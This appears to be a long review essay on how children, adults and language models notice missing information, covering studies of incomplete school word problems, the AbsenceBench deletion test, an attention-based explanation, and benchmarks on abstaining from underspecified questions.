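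Pupils gave arithmetical answers to an average of 2.87 of the five problems in the mathematics class and 2.33 in the language class. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 24 pupils in each class, the study could easily have missed a real effect of the setting.

The captain's age has no connection with the animals, but most incomplete problems make sense apart from the missing information. Jiménez and Verschaffel tested a more ordinary case with 300 Spanish pupils, 50 in each of grades 1 to 6. In their problem, Maria has 13 euros, her friend Ana gives her 7 towards a circus ticket, and the pupil must work out how much money Ana has now. The answer depends on how much Ana had to begin with, which the problem doesn't include. An interviewer read the problem to each child, who had to answer and then explain the answer. Only 18.3% said that the problem lacked the information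 needed to solve it.

The same children also tried three other unusual problems. They did best, with 57.3% correct, when a problem contained a number they did not need.

| Grade | Correct when a needed amount was missing | Correct when there was an unneeded number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 34% |
| 2 | 4% | 32% |
| 3 | 18% | 48% |
| 4 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 22% | 78% |
| 6 | 34% | 82% |

The 18.3% comes from a single, rather tricky problem. About a third of all the children answered 20 euros, which is how much Maria has. Some may have misheard whose money the question was about and so correctly solved a problem with no missing information.

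The figure also leaves out some children who noticed the gap. About 13% of the 300 realised that an amount was missing but supplied it themselves. One decided that Ana must have started with exactly 7 euros and so had nothing left, because otherwise the problem would have given the amount. Including these children and those who answered correctly, nearly a third of the 300 noticed the gap, but only about three in five of them said that they could not solve the problem.

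### Whether school teaches children to expect an answer

Jiménez and Verschaffel favour the view that children learn from their lessons, without being told, that every problem has an answer. They pick this up from the problems they meet and from how teachers respond. It is part of what the education researcher Guy Brousseau called the "didactical contract", the largely unspoken rules of a mathematics class.

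Textbook problems give children little reason to look for missing information. One study found that only 3.1%, 1.6% and 0.6% of addition problems in textbooks from three major Spanish publishers had missing or superfluous information. Teachers may reinforce the habit of not looking. When trainee teachers in another study judged answers to problems that needed real-world common sense, they rated answers that simply followed the arithmetic considerably more favourably than answers that took reality into account.

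Children's mistakes fit this account too. Among first graders, three quarters of the errors on the four unusual problems came from adding all the numbers. By grade 6 this was less than half, and more errors came from subtraction, multiplication and division, which the pupils had learned by then. Puchalska and Semadeni found in 1987 that many children aged 7 to 12 recognised that a problem was unsolvable, but most of these children thought a better pupil or the teacher could solve it.

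But if schooling were the whole explanation, children with more of it should do worse. Radatz's results fit that prediction, but those of Baruk and of Jiménez and Verschaffel contradict it. General reasoning improves with age and could outweigh a bad habit learned at school, so older children's better results don't refute the schooling explanation. Jiménez and Verschaffel acknowledge that they inferred the children's beliefs from their answers rather than measuring them. Comparing children taught with and without incomplete problems would be more informative. Jiménez and Verschaffel cite teaching experiments in which changing both the mix of problems and the way they were taught improved children's approach.

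This account closely resembles the one Tong and colleagues give for reasoning models, which are also trained on problems that state everything needed to solve them. In both cases, the expectation that a problem is complete is usually correct. When at least 97% of textbook problems contain exactly the information needed, a pupil who gets stuck is far more likely to have misunderstood the problem than to have found a faulty one.

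### Adults asked whether a question has an answer

Adults did much better in an experiment that Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues ran to get a human standard to compare with language models (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The researchers recruited 126 English speakers online and analysed the 83 who passed every part of an attention check. Each person worked through six questions from a set of 24, half of them school mathematics problems and half common-sense questions. Half of each kind had no definite answer. The unanswerable mathematics problems lacked one quantity, like James's problem without the sprint length.

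Participants labelled each question "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was wrong. Tsvilodub and colleagues made some questions worth more points towards a bonus of up to 20 pence, to see whether people tried harder for a larger reward.

People labelled both answerable and unanswerable questions correctly more often than chance, but they were better at recognising the answerable ones. For unanswerable questions, the analysis gave a 96% probability that they did better than chance, which is 50% with two labels. That is good evidence of some ability, but not of near-perfect performance. The difference in accuracy came from the mathematics problems, where some people still took an incomplete problem for a complete one. People who answered an unanswerable question had often made an assumption. For instance, a person asked who the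 prime minister is might name the one in their own country.

Overall, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. In mathematics, they spent longer on difficult answerable problems than on unanswerable ones, and difficulty did not affect how long they spent on unanswerable problems. We would expect this if people stop working when they reach a gap. Response time is only a rough measure of effort because it includes reading and typing. When more points were at stake, people took longer and their typed answers were slightly more accurate, but the improvement seemed to come mainly from the answerable questions.

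The experiment made gaps unusually easy to find. Participants read beforehand that some tasks had no definite answer, perhaps because information was missing, and saw a worked example of each kind. A box on every screen reminded them what the two labels meant. The researchers did this because people might otherwise hesitate to say a question had no answer. They also excluded a third of the participants, and the rest were probably more attentive than average.

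Not all the unanswerable questions were incomplete. Of the six common-sense ones, two rested on a false premise, two had answers that nobody knows, and only two left the meaning of the question open. The experiment therefore measures how well attentive adults can sort questions when they know that some have no answer, not how often they would notice an unexpected gap.

### Why the same people can find gaps and miss them

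Adults are better at arithmetic than seven-year-olds, which explains part of the contrast with the children. The participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment also had good reason to look for gaps, because half of their questions had no answer, compared with at most a few per cent of textbook problems. They could report a gap by pressing a button, whereas a pupil who leaves an answer blank in a mathematics test may expect to lose a mark.

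Margolis (2008), in *A note on neglect defaulting*, offers a general reason why expectations matter so much. People ignore possibilities that are usually safe to ignore. In familiar situations they know when to make an exception, but in artificial puzzles they often don't. They learn from a warning and a few examples that the puzzle is one of the exceptions.

But people don't always notice gaps, even when asked about them. When Gehlbach and colleagues asked directly whether the information was adequate, people with half the arguments rated it as highly as people with all of them. Fischhoff's participants had a similar hint in the line for "all other problems", but most of them used it too little.

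Whether people notice that information is missing seems to depend on whether they can work out what ought to be there. Anyone who tries to calculate how much money Ana has left will find that they need to know how much she started with. But someone who reads an article with three arguments for a merger can't tell from it how many there are against. They have to learn that elsewhere, just as shoppers use their own expertise, a rival product or a fuller list of features to notice what is missing. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that people stop and ask themselves whether they have enough information, and perhaps write down their open questions before judging. They did not test this, but their results suggest that listing questions would help more than pausing.

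None of these researchers gave comparable adults the same arithmetic problems with and without first asking whether the problems were answerable, so it is unknown how much of the adults' success came from being asked.

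## Models asked to find what was deleted from a text

*AbsenceBench* gives a model both the complete text and a copy with lines deleted, so the model can see what was left out, unlike readers of the one-sided articles about a school merger. The best models of early 2025 still failed to identify many of the missing lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate one part of a text to another.

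### The test and its results

The test has 4,302 items of three kinds. The poems are 100 to 1,000 lines long. The number sequences rise, fall or come in random order. The code changes come from GitHub, a website where programmers propose edits to each other's software as lists of lines to add and remove. Fu and colleagues deleted about 10% of the lines or numbers, so 117, 121, 125, 129, 133 might become 117, 125, 129, 133. They then gave each model the original and the edited version, asked it to list only what was missing, and counted a line only if the model reproduced it exactly. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments), which is short for these models because they all accept at least 32,000.

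The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for some of the 14 models.

| Model | Average | Poems | Code changes | Number sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 30.9 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 40.0 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 35.7 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 79.3 | 26.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 |
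| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 38.7 | 23.1 | 29.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 17.3 | 21.9 |

The results on number sequences may slightly overstate the models' ability, because when a sequence rises by four each time, a missing number is obvious from the cut version alone. Code was hard for every model, and the models that did well on other material had little or no advantage.

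Reasoning raised Gemini's average score from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6, though Claude's score on poems fell slightly. When reasoning, the models wrote an average of about 8,000 extra tokens per item, nearly three times the length of the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the whole document as they reasoned. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length.

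Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, as Fu and colleagues found by varying the share of deleted lines between zero and a half for three models. They suggest that heavy cutting tends to remove several lines in a row. A model that has found the start of such a passage can keep copying, but with scattered deletions it has to find its place again each time.

Part of the effect may come from the F1 score itself, which can rise with the number of missing lines even if the model is no better at finding them. Suppose a model finds 80% of the lines missing from a 100-line poem and also lists five lines that are still there. Its F1 is 0.84 if 50 lines are missing but 0.70 if 10 are. A model that copied out the entire poem would score 0.67 with 50 lines missing and 0.18 with 10 missing.

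These models are all old by now, and there appear to be no published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models released in 2026. The project's website still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. The closest thing to an update is *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper. It tested three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, on the same task, using contracts, code changes and long sets of school mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings, but overall performance was still "far from ceiling". Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 on the contracts but mostly did not help Gemini. Flash and Haiku are the small, cheap members of their families, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. A model that can run programs could avoid the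 difficulty by using an ordinary file-comparison tool.

### Deletions compared with insertions

The task is much like the "needle in a haystack" test, which is easy for models and involves finding a stray piece of text in a long document. Fu and colleagues built a version of that test that matched their own more closely. They left the poems and code changes whole and inserted about as many lines about Harry Potter as they had deleted in their own test.

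| Model | Poems, lines deleted | Code, lines deleted | Poems, lines inserted | Code, lines inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 35.7 | 99.5 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 31.3 | 99.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 29.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 57 points lower on deletions than on insertions. But the inserted lines were about Harry Potter, so they stood out in an old poem or a list of code edits, and the instructions told the models what the lines were about. A model could ignore the original and list every line about Harry Potter, so the insertion scores don't measure how well it compares two texts.

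Tong, Xu and colleagues made the inserted lines harder to spot. They added artificial clauses to contracts, artificial code to code changes and new word problems to the mathematics, and made the new lines similar in length to the old ones. The models still found nearly all the insertions in code, and Claude, the most erratic of the three, scored about 0.95 on mathematics when the text was otherwise clean. This is better evidence that insertions are easier to find than deletions, though some of the new lines would still have looked out of place. One sample clause is about payments by a company called Vantedge Capital, which would be odd in a contract between two other firms.

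Neither study used the same pair of texts for both tasks, which would have been a cleaner comparison. If a model sees the cut poem first and the complete one second, the missing lines become added lines. The lines would then be the same in both tasks, so their content could not explain any advantage for additions.

The asymmetry also appears when the errors are inconspicuous and the model has no complete version to consult. *AutoIndexer* (2026) describes a model trained to correct faulty drafts. The model edited about 90% of drafts with extra or wrong tokens, but only 43% of those with missing tokens. It also edited about 10% of drafts with no errors.

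In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which are meant to list every correct answer. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a comparison that subtracted false alarms on correct keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrongly included answers and 0.09 for missing ones, and the rate for missing answers was not clearly above zero.

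These two results have a simple explanation. A reviewer can check an extra answer on its own, but has to think of a missing one before checking it. Similarly, a sentence may still read well after losing an adjective. Neither point applies to *AbsenceBench*, where the model can read the missing line in the original text.

### The attention hypothesis

For every token, a layer of attention computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together give a score, which is high if the two match in whatever respect that part of the network has learned to compare. The network turns the scores into weights and uses them to average the values. In symbols, the weight that token t gives to token i is

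weight(t, i) = exp(qₜ · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ),

and the output for token t is the sum of weight(t, i) × vᵢ. Both sums run over token t and the tokens before it.

A line missing from the recitation has no tokens there, so it has no keys to match and no values to contribute. An inserted line has both, and a query that responds to unusual text can match it directly. Fu and colleagues think this is why models find insertions so much more easily than deletions. They call this an initial hypothesis in the body of their paper, but in the abstract they make the stronger claim of a fundamental limitation.

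The hypothesis is plausible, but the missing line still exists in the original, so a model can search the recitation for a copy of it. Failing to find one would be informative. Take a poem of 100 lines from which a student has dropped 10, and treat each line as one token for simplicity. Suppose that the model is checking for line 12, and that a matching line scores 6 and all others score 0. If the student recited the line, its weight among the 90 lines of the recitation is

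e⁶ / (e⁶ + 89) ≈ 0.82,

and the output mostly reflects that line. If the student skipped it, each of the 90 lines gets a weight of about 0.01, and the output is a blur of the whole recitation. The weights always add up to 1, so attention can't return an empty result. But later layers could learn to tell a sharp match from a blur.

The same example suggests another reason why the task is hard. The original also contains line 12, so unless the network keeps the two copies apart, the query will find a match whether or not the student recited the line. Across all 190 lines, matching lines would get 81% of the weight if line 12 appears in both copies and 68% if it appears only in the original. The network would then have to distinguish two matches from one, rather than one match from none.

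The order of the texts also matters, because each token can draw only on earlier ones. When the model processes line 12 of the original, it has not yet reached the recitation, so it can compare the two only later, while it reads the recitation or writes its answer. For example, line 13 directly follows line 11 in the recitation, and the network could detect the skipped line there.

There is some evidence for both possibilities. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the two texts to after them, Claude's score on a set of poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1, so knowing the task while reading seems to help. A result in *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) points to the answering stage. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 20,000 examples of a similar task with sentences from books. They then restricted its attention so that the sentences could not draw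 on one another, while the question and answer could still draw on everything. This made almost no difference to its performance on that task. The restriction did much more harm on tasks that involve comparing every passage with every other, such as finding the unmatched passages in two shuffled collections. The evidence is not conclusive, because three quarters of the model's layers use another mechanism that can carry information from one sentence to the next.

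### Marking the gaps

Fu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by placing a marker with the words "missing line" at each deletion. Average F1 rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of ten underscores raised the averages somewhat less, to 81.3, 46.5 and 54.5.

These are large gains, but the marker both puts a token in the gap, as the hypothesis requires, and shows the model where the gap is. The model then only has to find the preceding line in the original and copy the next one. We would expect this to help if models have trouble locating gaps for any reason, so Fox and colleagues seem to go too far in regarding the test as confirming the attention account. They also point out that someone checking a document could not use the remedy, because placing the marker requires already knowing where the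 gap is.

Even with the markers, the models did much worse than with insertions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 30.2 on poems with unmarked deletions, 50.4 with marked deletions and 99.5 with insertions, so the markers closed less than a third of the difference. They closed about two fifths of the difference for Llama and half for Claude. The models evidently had trouble finding both the gap and the right place in the original.

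A better test would put the same neutral mark between all the lines of the recitation, whether or not a line was missing there. Every gap would then have a token, without the marks revealing where the gaps are. The recitation already has something similar, because the line break after line 11 sits where line 12 should be. If a token at the gap is enough for attention to work, it is unclear why the line break doesn't suffice.

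Another result suggests that the hypothesis is not a full explanation. Tong, Xu and colleagues inserted spaces into words, mainly to study how models cope with badly scanned text. In one version, they put a space after the first character of some words in both copies. On code changes, all three models found more of the deleted lines as the number of split words increased. Tong, Xu and colleagues think the spaces helped by breaking up the long names that programmers give to parts of their code, which are otherwise hard for models to process. The spaces did not fill any gaps, so at least some of the difficulty with code seems to come from matching the lines that are still there.

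Attention can also encode an absence indirectly. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using a standard technique to break the output of its attention layers into thousands of "features", each active for a particular kind of text. One feature responds to the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". But if the word "twitter" comes earlier in the text, it draws attention away from the "://" and the feature becomes less active. Full activation therefore provides the rest of the network with evidence that "twitter" is absent.

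Friedman and colleagues found such rules in over a quarter of the features in the first layer. To check that the competing word was responsible, they took texts that activated a feature and added the word to the beginning one to four times. The more times they added it, the less active the feature became. They also found features that depend on how often a word occurs, such as one that is usually more active when "games" appears repeatedly. A feature like this could help a model distinguish a line that appears in both copies of a text from a line that appears in only one.

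These features show that the absence of a token can affect what attention computes, but *AbsenceBench* requires much more. GPT-2 learned its response to "twitter" from a vast amount of text in which that word mattered. A model looking for a deleted line has to detect the absence of something it may have just read for the first time, and then identify the line.

### Whether models share the human bias

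Fu and colleagues take the contrast between insertions and deletions as a sign that models fail for completely different reasons than people do, but they did not test any people. In the closest human experiment, adults comparing two table settings also found additions more easily than deletions. Models and people may well find deletions harder for different reasons, but the scores alone can't establish that.

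People often overlook the possibility that there are none of something, a habit called the neglect-zero effect. For example, "fewer than three circles are red" is true if no circles are red, but people often take it to mean that some are. Similarly, people take "each circle is red or blue" to mean that there are circles of both colours, although it would be true if they were all red. In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) adapted an experiment on people to test whether models do the same.

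In the main trials, participants matched a sentence such as "fewer than three of the circles are red" to one of two pictures. One picture had no red circles. The other was covered, and participants were supposed to choose it only if the visible picture did not fit the sentence. People who overlook that zero is fewer than three will choose the covered picture. The models received the pictures as written descriptions, such as "4 yellow circles in the upper half".

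Each main trial followed a preliminary trial that showed a different sentence with two visible pictures, one of them plainly wrong. In half of these preliminary trials, the other picture showed an empty case, so participants had to accept it. If people normally neglect such cases, having to consider one should make them more likely to accept the next. The four sessions used different preliminary sentences. The table shows how often people and models accepted the picture with no red circles in each session. The figures for people come from the original experiment.

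| Preliminary sentence | People | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At most two …" | 64.7% | 97.1% | 74.1% | 98.8% |
| "Each … is red or blue" | 44.0% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 98.5% |
| "Some …" | 38.7% | 96.2% | 29.8% | 99.0% |
| Unrelated sentence | 49.0% | 97.2% | 49.5% | 99.1% |

Gemma and GPT-5 nano almost always accepted the empty case, which is good evidence that they did not neglect it in this task. Llama is harder to interpret. After unrelated sentences, it rejected the empty case about as often as people did. Tanaka and colleagues still conclude that it lacks the human effect, because having to accept one empty picture made it less rather than more likely to accept the next. This shows that Llama does not respond to the preliminary trials as people do, but does not explain why it rejected so many correct pictures.

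The study is also small. It began with six models, but Tanaka and colleagues excluded three smaller versions of Gemma for getting too many of the simple control questions wrong, along with more than half of the runs of Gemma 3 27B. The written descriptions may also have affected the results. One theory is that people neglect empty cases because they prefer to think about concrete examples, but a model that reads "4 yellow circles" only has to work out that zero is fewer than three.

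Neglecting zero concerns how people interpret a sentence, which is different from ignoring an absent cue. The participants don't have to learn anything, and the pictures contain all the information they need. Someone could accept that "fewer than three" includes zero and still take a long time to discover that a card is good when it has no triangle. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether models have the feature-positive effect.

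Researchers could give models the card task that Newman, Wolff and Hearst gave people, with each card written as a list of symbols. The symbol that matters should appear on half of the cards. The symbols should be invented and changed for each run, so that the model can't rely on published accounts of the experiment.

The measure would be how many cards the model needs before it reliably guesses right. Any difference might be smaller than the one Newman, Wolff and Hearst found, because a model can refer back to all the earlier cards, as Rassin's participants could with their groups of symbols. Testing models both with and without written reasoning would be useful, because a model that reasons at length might list every symbol and check both possibilities, which could hide a bias in what it picks up from the examples alone.

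Another version could also test the attention hypothesis. Each card would list every possible symbol with a "yes" or a "no", so an absent triangle would appear as "triangle: no". If models struggle with absences because there is no token to attend to, this should remove the difficulty. Spelling out the absences did not help the students Cherubini and colleagues tested. If it helped models a great deal, that would suggest that the bias has a different cause in models than in people, even if the resulting behavior looked the same.

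## Models given problems with a needed fact removed

*AbsenceBench* gives a model the complete text, but a model that receives James's problem without the sprint length has only the shortened version and must work out what the answer depends on. The best-known studies of such problems tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which often gave an answer anyway. The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on a related test, although the facts in its problems are contradictory rather than missing.

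### How researchers build unsolvable problems

Fan and colleagues built incomplete problems in three ways. For 50 of them, a program combined undefined variables into formulas, as in "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" For another 300, they shuffled the stories and questions of elementary word problems, so that a story about how many cookies Paco ate is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. They made the rest by deleting one premise from ordinary problems, 582 from school mathematics (including the one about James) and 58 from competitions.

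A problem may still be solvable after a number is deleted, so Fan and colleagues inspected the results by hand and discarded any school problem that a reader could still solve. Tong and colleagues needed 120,000 incomplete problems for training, too many to inspect by hand, so they used a language model to filter them. In a comparison on 556 problems, human experts agreed with 94.4% of the filter's judgments that a problem was unsolvable. Three experts checked the 274 problems that Tong and colleagues used for testing.

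If a problem has a precise mathematical form, a program can confirm that a needed fact is missing. For *MIRA-Math*, Al Bateh and Saab (2026) generated 2,310 problems on topics such as circuits, probabilities and recurring sequences, then withheld one fact from each. Their programs use algebra, or list the possible solutions, to check that several answers fit without the fact and only one fits with it. Because the problems are new, a model can't recall the missing fact from a published original.

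### Results by type of gap

Fan and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows how often, in per cent, six of them abstained on each kind of incomplete problem. The last three in the table are reasoning models.

| Model | Mismatched question | Undefined variables | Premise deleted, school | Premise deleted, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 70.0 | 46.9 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 85.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
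| Gemini 1.5 | 99.0 | 20.0 | 54.5 | 5.8 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 30.8 |
| o3-mini | 93.0 | 76.0 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 3.8 |

On the school problems, GPT-4o abstained on only 0.5% of the complete versions and DeepSeek-R1 on only 0.2%, so nearly all their abstentions were responses to a missing fact.

Ten of the 12 models rejected at least 84% of the mismatched questions. Nothing in Paco's story concerns pencils, so the word "pencils" is enough for a reader to reject the question without doing any arithmetic. James's problem has no such clue, because every remaining sentence belongs there. The contrast suggests that models are much better at detecting something that doesn't fit than at detecting that something necessary is absent, and they show the same pattern with inserted and deleted lines. A good score on mismatched questions is therefore little evidence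 that a model checks whether it has enough information. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets come from different collections of problems and the mismatched ones were easier to begin with.

Missing premises were even harder for models to notice in competition problems. A model may have to work through part of such a problem before it can tell that a premise is missing, and it has little chance of noticing if it can't solve the complete version.

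The formulas don't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1 rejected only 6% of them and Gemini 1.5 only 20%, even though an undefined variable is about as easy to see as a gap can be. When the entire question was "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. Perhaps models try to solve the formulas because they look so much like algebra exercises. The scoring may also be harsh, because a model that repeats ln(a + b) has given a correct expression but has not pointed out that a and b are undefined.

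Fan and colleagues focused on how much the models wrote. DeepSeek-R1's responses to school problems averaged 1,226 tokens when the problem was complete and 3,246 when it was not, while GPT-4o's averaged 212 and 202. DeepSeek-R1 usually suggested early on that the problem might have no solution, but kept reasoning and answered anyway. Long reasoning doesn't always end in a guess, though, because o1 also wrote more about incomplete problems (838 tokens, up from 348) and still abstained more often than GPT-4o.

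### Whether reasoning training makes models worse

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta built a much broader test, *AbstentionBench*, from 20 datasets and gave it to 20 models. Its more than 35,000 unanswerable questions are of six kinds. Two kinds lack information: questions whose context leaves out a needed detail, and questions where the user's intention is unclear. The other four are questions with a false premise, questions of opinion, questions that nobody can answer, and questions about events too recent for the model's training data.

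The models did well on questions that nobody can answer, with almost perfect scores on one dataset of such questions. Questions with false premises remained difficult. Results on questions with missing context were often poor and varied widely between datasets.

Kirichenko and colleagues made the missing-context questions in three of the datasets by taking mathematics and science questions and deleting everything before the final question. James's problem would become "How many total meters does he run a week?" On the school mathematics dataset, models that were better at the complete problems tended to abstain more often on the incomplete ones.

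Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. One reasoning model was a version of Llama 3.3 trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the other was s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average across all six kinds of question, and they also abstained less on the mathematics and science datasets alone. Reasoning training is supposed to help in these subjects, and it did make s1.1 more accurate on the answerable questions.

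When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, it solved more of the complete problems, but it abstained about as often as before on one dataset and less often on another. The results for o1 were mixed. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) abstained about equally often.

The trouble with missing context may begin before reasoning training. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models released with a copy from each stage of training. The first stage, which trains the model to imitate good responses, improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. A later stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention overall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example responses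 in the first stage included few incomplete prompts.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six pairs of smaller models, each with an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version. They gave the models 500 questions from *AbstentionBench* and 500 school mathematics problems, and told them in the prompt that information might be missing. The reasoning models answered complete questions more reliably than they abstained on unanswerable ones. The instruction-tuned versions showed the opposite pattern, mostly because of four of the six pairs.

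Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. However, the statistic they give is the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also grow if training only improved the answers. *AbstentionBench* is stronger evidence on this point because it compares abstention directly, though with only two pairs of models.

Every reasoning model also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment. But the people only had to choose between two labels, while the models wrote free responses that another model judged.

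Reinforcement learning on complete problems only made one model worse at handling incomplete problems and another slightly better. Tong and colleagues scored responses to incomplete problems as 0 for a silent guess, 25 for an openly stated assumption, 50 for a refusal, 75 for a formula and 100 for a question about the missing fact. After the training, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 22.81 to 8.66, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.28 to 6.18. The Qwen model had already been trained on some of the researchers' own synthetic data, which probably raised its starting score and left more room for it to fall.

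### Choosing the question that would fill the gap

A model that notices a gap still has to identify what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this by giving a model an incomplete problem and having it choose, from a list, a question whose answer would make the problem solvable.

They describe a problem as a set of variables, the values each variable can take, the constraints that link them, the values already given, and a target y. Take their example of Janet, who had some eggs, ate one and wants to know how many are left. If x₀ is the number she had and x₁ the number she ate, the constraint is y = x₀ − x₁ and the only given value is x₁ = 1. Let C stand for the constraints and A for the given values. A problem is underspecified if and only if

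C ∧ A ⇒ ¬Known(y),

which means that the constraints and the given values do not settle y. A variable x is sufficient if learning its value would settle y:

C ∧ A ∧ Known(x) ⇒ Known(y).

In the Janet problem, knowing x₀ is enough to find the answer. Asking about x₁ would be useless because the problem already gives it. Every incomplete problem in *QuestBench* needs only one more fact. A problem that needs five would need only one after four good questions, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on how models would do when more facts are missing.

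This definition excludes ambiguity, where a request has several meanings but each would lead to an answer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity is easier to detect than a missing fact, because the request contains the competing meanings but no sign of the missing fact.

*QuestBench* has three kinds of problem. The logic problems give rules about Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and ask whether she has some other property. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks when the model can see only part of the starting arrangement. Some of these can be solved as they stand, in which case the right choice is "No questions needed". The school mathematics problems come both in words and as equations. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the models had no worked examples to follow.

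| Model | Logic | Planning | Mathematics, equations | Mathematics, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |

The mathematics problems have three or four variables on average, while the logic problems have 38 and the planning problems 46. An ordinary search program limited to ten steps finds the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. When Li and colleagues added a "not sure" option, the models tended not to choose it on the planning problems.

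GPT-4o chose the right question for 86.8% of the math word problems but abstained on only 46.9% of Fan and colleagues' school problems. Both sets derive from the same public collection. GPT-4o can evidently identify the missing fact in a school problem more often than it points out, unprompted, that a fact is missing. Part of the difference is due to the format, because a list of questions signals that something may be missing and narrows the search to a few candidates.

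Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing fact, kept only the problems that a model then solved, and rescored its choice of question on those. GPT-4o's score rose from 24.5% to 33.4% in planning. It stayed at 27.4% in logic, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that solving a problem and knowing what it lacks are separate skills. The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter was easy to pass. Each answer is true or false, and a problem counted as solved if the model got any one of its several versions right, so random guessing would pass a problem with two versions 75% of the time. GPT-4o passed all 1,150 problems, so the filter removed none of them and its score could not change.

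*MIRA-Math* provides no list, so the model has to ask for the missing fact in its own words. A second model, GPT-4o mini, supplies the fact only if the request matches it. For example, a model shown a circuit diagram with one resistance missing has to ask for that value. The table reports getting the fact and using it separately, again in per cent.

| Model | Obtained the missing fact | Gave the right final answer |
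|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 80.0 | 68.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.4 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 3.3 |

GPT-5.1 obtained the missing fact hardly more often than GPT-4o mini, though it was far better at the mathematics. The model holding the fact may have rejected some good requests, which would limit every model's score to a similar level. But some failures were due to the model being tested. In one transcript, it identified that a rate was missing but kept requesting the wrong one until it ran out of requests. Al Bateh and Saab also tell each model how many requests it may make, which strongly suggests that a request is needed. Their results therefore measure how well models identify a missing fact after a hint that something is missing.

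### The newest models

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026), Yang and Wang tested 14 models, including some of the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 30 pairs of mechanics problems they had written. One version of each problem was sound, and the other had a single value or assumption changed to make it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. In the flawed version, a gauge shows that the beam's left end has sunk by 2.84 mm, but the other figures imply that it lifts by 3.49 mm.

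Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems. Within the Claude Opus family, rejections rose from 7 for Opus 4.8 to 23 for Opus 5 and 30 for Opus 5.5. The smaller models Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only 3 and 2. Thirty problems is a small sample, and a model that catches 90% of flaws would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30.

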